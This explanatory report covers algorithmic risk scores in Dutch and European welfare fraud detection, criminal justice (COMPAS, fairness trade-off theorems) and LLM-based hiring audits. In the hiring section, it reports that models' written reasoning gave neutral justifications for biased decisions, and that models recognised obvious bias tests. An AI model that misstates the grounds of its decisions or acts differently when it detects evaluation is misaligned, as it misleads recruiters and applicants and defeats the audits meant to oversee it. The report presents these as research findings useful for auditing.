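The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. In June 2026 people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents should not have qualified, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. The ministry will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the sources are right, the mistake delayed help for the real victims, and official recognition, which the 2024 study relied on, is a rough measure of who suffered.

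Nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, which follow a simpler first check, were complete by the start of 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Parents who lost more than the standard payment are still waiting. One route to extra compensation is a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. It was handling about 300 cases a month in September and would need to handle 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). Parents there waited 180 days before anyone took up their claim, according to a newspaper report cited by the MP Moinat in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The cabinet has since proposed a law that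 would set out the steps and deadlines more clearly (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

Some families also lost their children to foster care. The government had promised to reassess the files of all these children but will not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag en de uitspraak van de* (2026), the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling.

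### SyRI and Rotterdam

The same court had already ruled on another Dutch system in February 2020. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from several public bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the law that authorised it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because nobody outside government could check how the system worked. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, which secrecy made impossible to assess, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government did not appeal. The judgment applied only to the law behind SyRI, and Rotterdam went on using its own model until 2021.

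Rotterdam's model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials investigated about 1,000 a year from the top of the list. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city gave Lighthouse the model and the code but withheld the training data on privacy grounds, then accidentally included much of it in the source code of some charts.

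The model was not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. A random sample had found some irregularity, often unintentional, in about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find something, about 32 in every 100 people chosen by the model would have had an irregularity. Age affected the scores more than any other input, and young people scored highest, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have had about 880.

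The journalists tested each input by changing it for everyone in a copy of the data. People were 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth when their Dutch was set to poor rather than good. Women were 1.25 times as likely to score in the top tenth as otherwise identical men, and an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as an invented single Dutch man. The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not tell how far these gaps matched real differences in irregularities.

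Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that government-backed auditors had also found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register that is apparently about Rotterdam, says the city uses the score only to invite people to an interview. For some of the people Lighthouse met, the investigation went as far as a home visit, and small errors could lead to large repayments.

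### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these problems. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker who decided which new welfare applications to send to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used only 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and, after objections, age. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved it.

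The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, told the city to drop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Fairness can be defined in several ways, and Amsterdam chose a definition under which each group should have the same share of people investigated needlessly. The city first tried the model on old applications, where a flag had no consequences. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities at nearly twice the rate of those with Western ones. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias.

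The engineers then changed how much each old file counted. For files that had deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western ones. For files that had not, they did the reverse. In tests, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that.

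In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Dutch |

The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at choosing them. The training data is probably part of the reason. More than half of the old files had warranted an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of claimants, so the scores were likely to be too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

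The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam contradicts Lighthouse's on performance. According to the city, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse had to rely on totals that the city calculated for it, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

The journalists and the city may disagree less about bias than they appear to, because the pilot was small. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 240 people, and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. So the journalists could be right that the model wrongly flagged more women in the pilot, and the city could be right that this didn't prove bias against women. Paul de Koning, who managed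 the pilot, wanted another year of testing.

Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. The project ended despite its human review. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes one employee who checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second who investigated and a third who decided.

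This result is discouraging for the idea that careful work produces a fair and useful score, though it comes from one pilot that lasted a few months. The care did limit the damage, since the city found the problems after 1,600 applications, while the national tax authority had run its model for more than six years. But Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured and has not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision".

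### Sweden, France and Britain

Other European agencies have defended their models more firmly. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which claims for time off with a sick child to investigate. In 2018 the social insurance inspectorate concluded that the system did not treat people equally, but the agency disputed its analysis. In 2024 Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the system wrongly selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others. The agency said it complied with Swedish law and refused to release details that might help people cheat.

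France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households that receive its benefits on their risk of being overpaid. Critics object that being poor or out of work, or working while receiving a disability benefit, raises the score. The agency replies that it is looking for overpayments, that these are more common when people's incomes change often, and that employees carry out the checks. It confirmed to Lighthouse that it had never audited the model for bias. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. The challenge was ongoing in June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

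In Britain, DWP's internal analysis of its advances model, which became public in late 2024, found statistically significant differences by age, disability, relationship status and nationality. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because staff make the final decision on flagged requests. That addresses who is refused money, but it doesn't explain why some groups, such as the foreign nationals in the IMA's later figures, face more checks. Staff have no say in who is checked, because the model picks the requests before they see them.

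## Measuring whether a score is accurate and fair

A group may face more checks than others because the model overrates its risk, or because the outcome really is more common in that group. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the scores with what people went on to do, because counting who gets checked can't separate them. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same score. Researchers have argued about this most over tools that predict whether defendants and prisoners will offend again.

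### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Most studies of these tools report a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose that police rearrest three released defendants, whose scores were 8, 6 and 3, and do not rearrest two others, whose scores were 5 and 2. The rearrested defendant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (all but the 3 and the 5), so the AUC is five-sixths, or 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would reach 1.

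Unlike the share of correct predictions, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a tool can't get a high AUC by flagging nobody. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a vendor halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, even though people with a 40% risk would now appear to have a 20% risk. Calibration measures whether the scores match actual outcomes. Among people given a 30% risk, about 30% should have the outcome. Calibration isn't enough alone either, because a tool that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

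*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais and colleagues, 2021), as cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reported AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that American courts use before trial, and called such results "good to excellent". *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people, and called the performance poor to moderate. The two ranges are similar, so the labels mean little. If each person who had the predicted outcome is paired with one who didn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.64 gives the wrong person the higher score in roughly 36 of every 100 pairs.

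The evidence behind these ranges is also weak. Fazel and colleagues judged that 14 of the 16 larger independent studies had a high risk of bias. Most American researchers could see the records of only one state, so they counted people who moved away and reoffended as not having reoffended. Small studies, and studies by a tool's own developers, tended to report higher AUCs. Only two of the 36 studies in the review reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In the larger of the two, with 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, so a predicted risk of 19% would have meant an actual risk closer to 10%.

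OxRec, a tool for released prisoners, shows that better reporting is possible. Its developers have published its full formula and tested its calibration, according to *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*. Fazel and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.76 for OxRec, but Fazel is one of its developers, so the review's warning about developers' studies applies.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County in Florida, which used them mainly for decisions on release before trial, and searched court records for new arrests within two years. They counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above as higher risk. These are the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism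 Algorithm*:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later rearrested. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

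Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, compared defendants who had received the same rating. Among those rated higher risk, police rearrested 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854), so a judge who sees that rating can draw much the same conclusion about a defendant from either group. ProPublica accepted this in its reply to the company but repeated that error rates differed between the two groups.

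Both sides calculated correctly, but they used different fractions of the same counts. The first fraction matters to a defendant who would not have reoffended, and the second matters to a judge deciding how seriously to take a score.

Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold for high risk was too low. But the disparity grew when only scores of 8 and above counted as high risk. Black defendants who were not rearrested were three times as likely as white ones to get such a score. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the disparity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the odds of a false positive were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

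In the same data, the score fails the vendor's own test more clearly when men are compared with women, a comparison that attracted less attention. Among defendants with high scores, 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who treated a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

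ProPublica also mistakenly left out of its dataset people it had followed for less than two years who had not reoffended, while keeping those who had. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but both sides accepted figures that were too high for the share of people rated as higher risk by COMPAS who reoffended. Those figures were about 60%, whereas the corrected base rate and the same error rates would give about 52%.

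### Why the two tests conflict

Simple arithmetic connects the two sides' figures. For any group, let

- p be the base rate
- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags
- FNR be the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom it misses
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

The people whom the tool flags correctly are a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

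FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of each. Yet an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Chouldechova's theorem follows directly: if a tool's PPV is the same in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be the same. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. (The theorem also leaves aside tools whose flags are never right.)

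In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Some imbalance in error rates was therefore unavoidable once the PPVs were close, but its size was not fixed. If the PPVs and false negative rates had both been equal across the groups, these base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones. Chouldechova estimated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal would have required the tool to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%.

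Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, people with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. Even if the true risk for every combination of recorded facts is known, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

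Suppose a score is calibrated in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Suppose also that people without the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people with the outcome have the same average score, y, in both. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). In the first group, x must then equal 1 − y, and in the second, x must equal three-sevenths of 1 − y. Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

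Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. A score can nearly meet all three only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem also covers human judges who assign probabilities to what defendants will do, so replacing the software with a person does not remove the conflict.

These are two or three of many definitions of fairness. Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. Another common definition compares the share of each group selected, as the four-fifths rule in American hiring does, regardless of what people went on to do.

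### What an institution can still choose

The theorems rule out meeting every definition at once, but an institution can still ask which kind of error does the most harm. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives defendants a long sentence if their score is high and a short one otherwise. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average sentence between the groups equals the extra length of the long sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the long sentence is a year longer, COMPAS's error rates would give Black defendants who would not have reoffended sentences about 2.6 months longer, on average, than those of white defendants who would not have reoffended.

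The institution can therefore reduce the harm without changing the score. If a high score led to a phone call instead of a year in prison, the gap in false positive rates would be the same but matter much less. If it led to something useful, such as drug treatment or help finding work, the people with reason to complain would be those the tool missed, and the false negative rate would be the one to equalise.

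The risk threshold for flagging someone can also change, depending on how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to flag someone wrongly. Estimates that Chouldechova cites range from 2.6 to more than 15 times worse. At 2.6 times, it makes sense to flag anyone with a risk above 28%, which is 1/(1 + 2.6). At 15 times, the threshold falls to about 6%. A court could also set a different threshold for each group and accept some difference in PPV, the share of flagged people who reoffend. Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference leaves a wide choice of error rates.

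Separate thresholds mean treating two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group, which many people would call unfair in itself. They can also reduce public safety, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that the reduction could be large in the Broward County data.

The loss may be smaller where the existing tool is poor. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, it missed 84% of those who returned to prison for a new offence. Its predictions were correct for 71.5% of people, compared with about 71% if nobody had been flagged. They also fitted a simple points formula to a much larger set of past releases.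 The formula missed 17% of those who returned, but it wrongly flagged 43% of those who did not, compared with 5% for RisCanvi.

The largest gap in false negative rates between any two groups was 15 percentage points under RisCanvi and averaged about 6 under the new formula. A search for fairer formulas of similar accuracy then reduced the largest gap of either kind to about 5 points, so most of the improvement on these releases came before the search.

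Chouldechova's theorem still applies. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with the same error rates for both will have a different PPV for each. In the Catalan data, 50% of people released before the age of 30 reoffended, compared with 36% of older people. Suppose a tool wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend and missed 31% of those who did, in both age groups. About 71% of the younger people it flagged would reoffend, compared with 58% of the older ones.

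### When the outcome is the wrong one

All of these tests compare the score with a recorded outcome, so a score can pass them even when that outcome is the wrong thing to predict. The best-known example is a commercial score used in American health care to pick out patients for extra help with complex needs, which was examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). The vendor had trained it to predict each patient's future cost, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

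The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both Black and white patients, so checking it against cost would not have revealed that it was badly biased as a measure of illness. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

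Criminal justice tools have a similar problem, because they usually predict arrest rather than crime. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of reported property crimes in 2015. If police catch half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, a score calibrated to their records will rate people in the first as twice as risky, even if the same share reoffend in both.

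This also affects the COMPAS dispute, because the fairness tests conflict when base rates differ, and nobody knows how much of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict outcomes less dependent on police resources, such as missing a court date. Singh and Castillo used a return to prison under a new sentence, partly because a conviction has at least been through a court. That measure still counts some people who return for a crime they committed before their first term, and it misses crimes the police never solved. DWP's fraud model has a similar weakness because it counts a refused request as a detected fraud.

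### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) give a small example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. In it, 100 people are described by two yes-or-no facts, with 25 people for each of the four combinations, and the outcome occurs only if exactly one of the facts is true. A formula that adds up points for each fact can classify at most three of the combinations correctly, and there are four ways to do that. All four formulas are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree about half of the people, and everyone is wrongly classified by one of them.

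Marx and colleagues found a model for ProPublica's data that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but changed the prediction for 17% of defendants. For 44%, the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate models a developer chose. Those are worst cases, since the researchers searched for the models that conflicted most.

The more accurate two models are, the less often they can give different answers about the same person, because one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of people can differ on at most 10%, while two that are each wrong about 35% could in theory differ on 70%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in medicine, as expected, larger models that were more accurate also gave conflicting answers less often.

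The Catalan study suggests that formulas can disagree much less than in the worst case, even when their accuracy is modest. Singh and Castillo compared 78 formulas with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. On average, any two formulas agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The people they disagreed on were mostly close to the threshold. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 44% from Florida, because Singh and Castillo did not search for the most extreme disagreements and they excluded formulas in which progress in rehabilitation could raise a person's score.

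How much models disagree also depends on whether they output a flag or a finer score. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that competing models could give the same person substantially different risk estimates. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a college admissions study by Lee, Alvero and colleagues, found that two similarly accurate models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

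It is unclear whether making a model fairer to groups makes it more arbitrary for individuals. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that fairness constraints can have this effect. Singh and Castillo suspect that their own constraints reduced arbitrariness by ruling out many of the formulas that would have given conflicting results.

When models disagree about a case, a developer can average them, which makes the result harder to explain, or adjust them until they agree more closely. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses work that takes the second approach. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the formulas, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In their test, this cut the share of people wrongly flagged from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders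 missed from 17% to 31%.

Part of that benefit may have come from correcting a separate bias in the training data. The data included recent reoffenders but left out recently released people who had not reoffended, because five years had not yet passed since their release. As a result, more than half of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test. Formulas fitted to such data tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score lowers the estimates.

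The software can also withhold a score when the models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that this reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy on the cases that were still scored. In a court or a benefit office, someone would still have to decide the other cases without a score.

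## Hiring, dismissal and tenant screening: bias and who is liable

An employer sees only how the people it hired perform, a problem known as selective labels. This makes the accuracy tests that researchers use on court scores hard to apply to hiring. Most audits of hiring software instead check whether it treats otherwise identical applicants from different groups differently. American discrimination lawsuits often start by comparing the share of each group's applicants who pass the screening.

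### From application to shortlist

Screening software first turns a CV into data, a step called parsing. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues describe the process at their employer, the vendor Eightfold. Its parser removes the applicant's name, location and phone number and sorts the rest into skills, experience and education. A model then compares the result with the job description and gives the applicant a score from 1 to 5. A general-purpose language model can do the same if its instructions include the CV, the job description and a request for a rating.

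Workday, another vendor, offers a tool called Candidate Skills Match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application and shows the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. Employers can switch it off.

The employer may set a cut-off and reject everyone below it. A ranking can have the same effect even if the software rejects nobody. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the other 450 applicants are in practice rejected, even though nobody set a cut-off.

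The way a language model is asked to assess CVs also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 CVs whose qualifications differed in known ways. Numerical scores generally reflected those differences better than pass-or-fail decisions. When the models compared two CVs, their choice depended significantly on which came first. An employer could run each comparison in both orders, but that would double the number of comparisons.

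### Swapping the names

Researchers have long tested human employers by sending them matching applications under different names. In one experiment with 108 large American companies, applicants with distinctively white names received callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a similar test of 14 language models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and gave a yes-or-no answer on offering a phone interview. The table gives the gaps for four of the models, in percentage points.

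| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favouring white names | 1.92, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names or men. Every later model either favoured Black names, by at most 3.01 points, or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first reversed the old bias and then reduced it.

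These averages understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of those differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the white name and others the Black one, but an individual applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

The most careful test of recent models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found even less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than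 those with white names on a five-point scale, and the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so it covers far fewer kinds of applicant than the number of requests suggests.

### Why audits point in different directions

The age of the model explains only part of the disagreement. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, changing the names and pronouns. The model rated women and minority candidates moderately higher, while GPT-3.5-turbo did the opposite in the test by Gao and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but they also used different jobs, application materials and questions.

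Adding detail to a prompt can bias a language model's hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with prompts that produced almost no bias and added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates, although every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral grounds for the biased decisions, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex reduced the differences to below 2.5%.

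*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found bias in the other direction, but it also varied more than names. In its tests, six freely downloadable models gave women lower scores when a job advertisement used stereotypically masculine language, and gave non-white candidates much lower scores when it used coded exclusionary language. But the main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which few real CVs contain.

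Models can also detect a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models an obvious comparison of identical CVs and asked them, in an open question, what the request had been for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all the candidates equal, but they did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. When the researchers disguised the comparison among CVs of varying quality, the models gave that description only 2% of the time. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, belonging to any racial group. An audit that always lists one group first could therefore mistake an effect of order for discrimination.

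The direction of bias can depend on which decision the researcher measures. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. The preference for female candidates also appears outside American settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models that assessed Japanese CVs in Japanese, and explicit instructions to be fair did not remove it.

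There is much less good evidence on age. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 34,500 CVs for invented men and women. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced, then rated older men highest. This shows that stereotypes can enter through a CV's content, but real applicants write their own work histories. For *Over 45 and looking for a job?* (2026), Blackham asked ChatGPT which age group a technology employer should hire to get "enthusiasm and new ideas". It left out people over 45, but when Blackham repeated the question months later, it suggested people from their 30s to their 50s. *BiasLab* (2026) asked models to agree or disagree with general statements and found that nine of ten slightly favoured older workers. None of the three gave a model real applications that differed only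 in age. Such a test would provide the most useful evidence for the largest American lawsuit over hiring software.

When the recent audits find that language models rate applicants with the same CV differently by race or sex, the gaps more often favour Black or female applicants, and they can grow when the instructions become more realistic. The audits do not support the common claim that the models generally mark these applicants down. But applicants from different groups seldom have the same CV, and a name-swap test cannot measure how those differences affect the results.

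### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The applicant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, but must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. In cases about race or sex, the employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm. Age cases are easier to defend, because the employer only needs a reasonable factor other than age.

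The usual first check on the disparity is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software passes 60 men and 40 women. Dividing the women's selection rate of 40% by the men's rate of 60% gives an impact ratio of 0.67. That is below 0.8, so the result deserves scrutiny. With 60 men selected, at least 48 women would have to pass to satisfy the rule.

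The rule is only a guide. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time if everyone had a 50% chance of passing. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, it would arise less than 1% of the time. The ratio can also look reassuring when nearly everyone passes. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass, the ratio is 0.92, but the software rejects women five times as often as men.

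The choice of cut-off can also change which group appears to be favoured. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only the teaching applicants whom GPT-3.5 gave the top rating of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and with 3 the groups were nearly equal. The differences at 5 and 4 were too uncertain to show which group the model favoured, but an employer that reported results for only one cut-off could mislead readers.

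Eightfold's study applied the four-fifths rule to about 10,000 real applications. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 under the company's own Match Score and between 0.640 and 0.809 under nine general-purpose models. The models were not given applicants' names, so the gaps came from something else in the applications. The gaps could reflect bias in how the models scored applications, real differences in qualifications, or both.

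A low ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a gap between Black and white applicants. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white ones, a ratio of 0.96. Its lowest ratio, 0.774, came from comparing Native American applicants, at 59.3%, with Asian applicants, at 76.6%. Eightfold has an interest in showing that its product is better than a general-purpose model. It also measured accuracy by whether applicants had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters saw the Match Score when they made those choices, the score would have an advantage in predicting them.

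### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies but does not mention software vendors. In the 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the software vendor Workday was not an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the law's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. Lin reasoned that a company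 becomes an agent when an employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs it.

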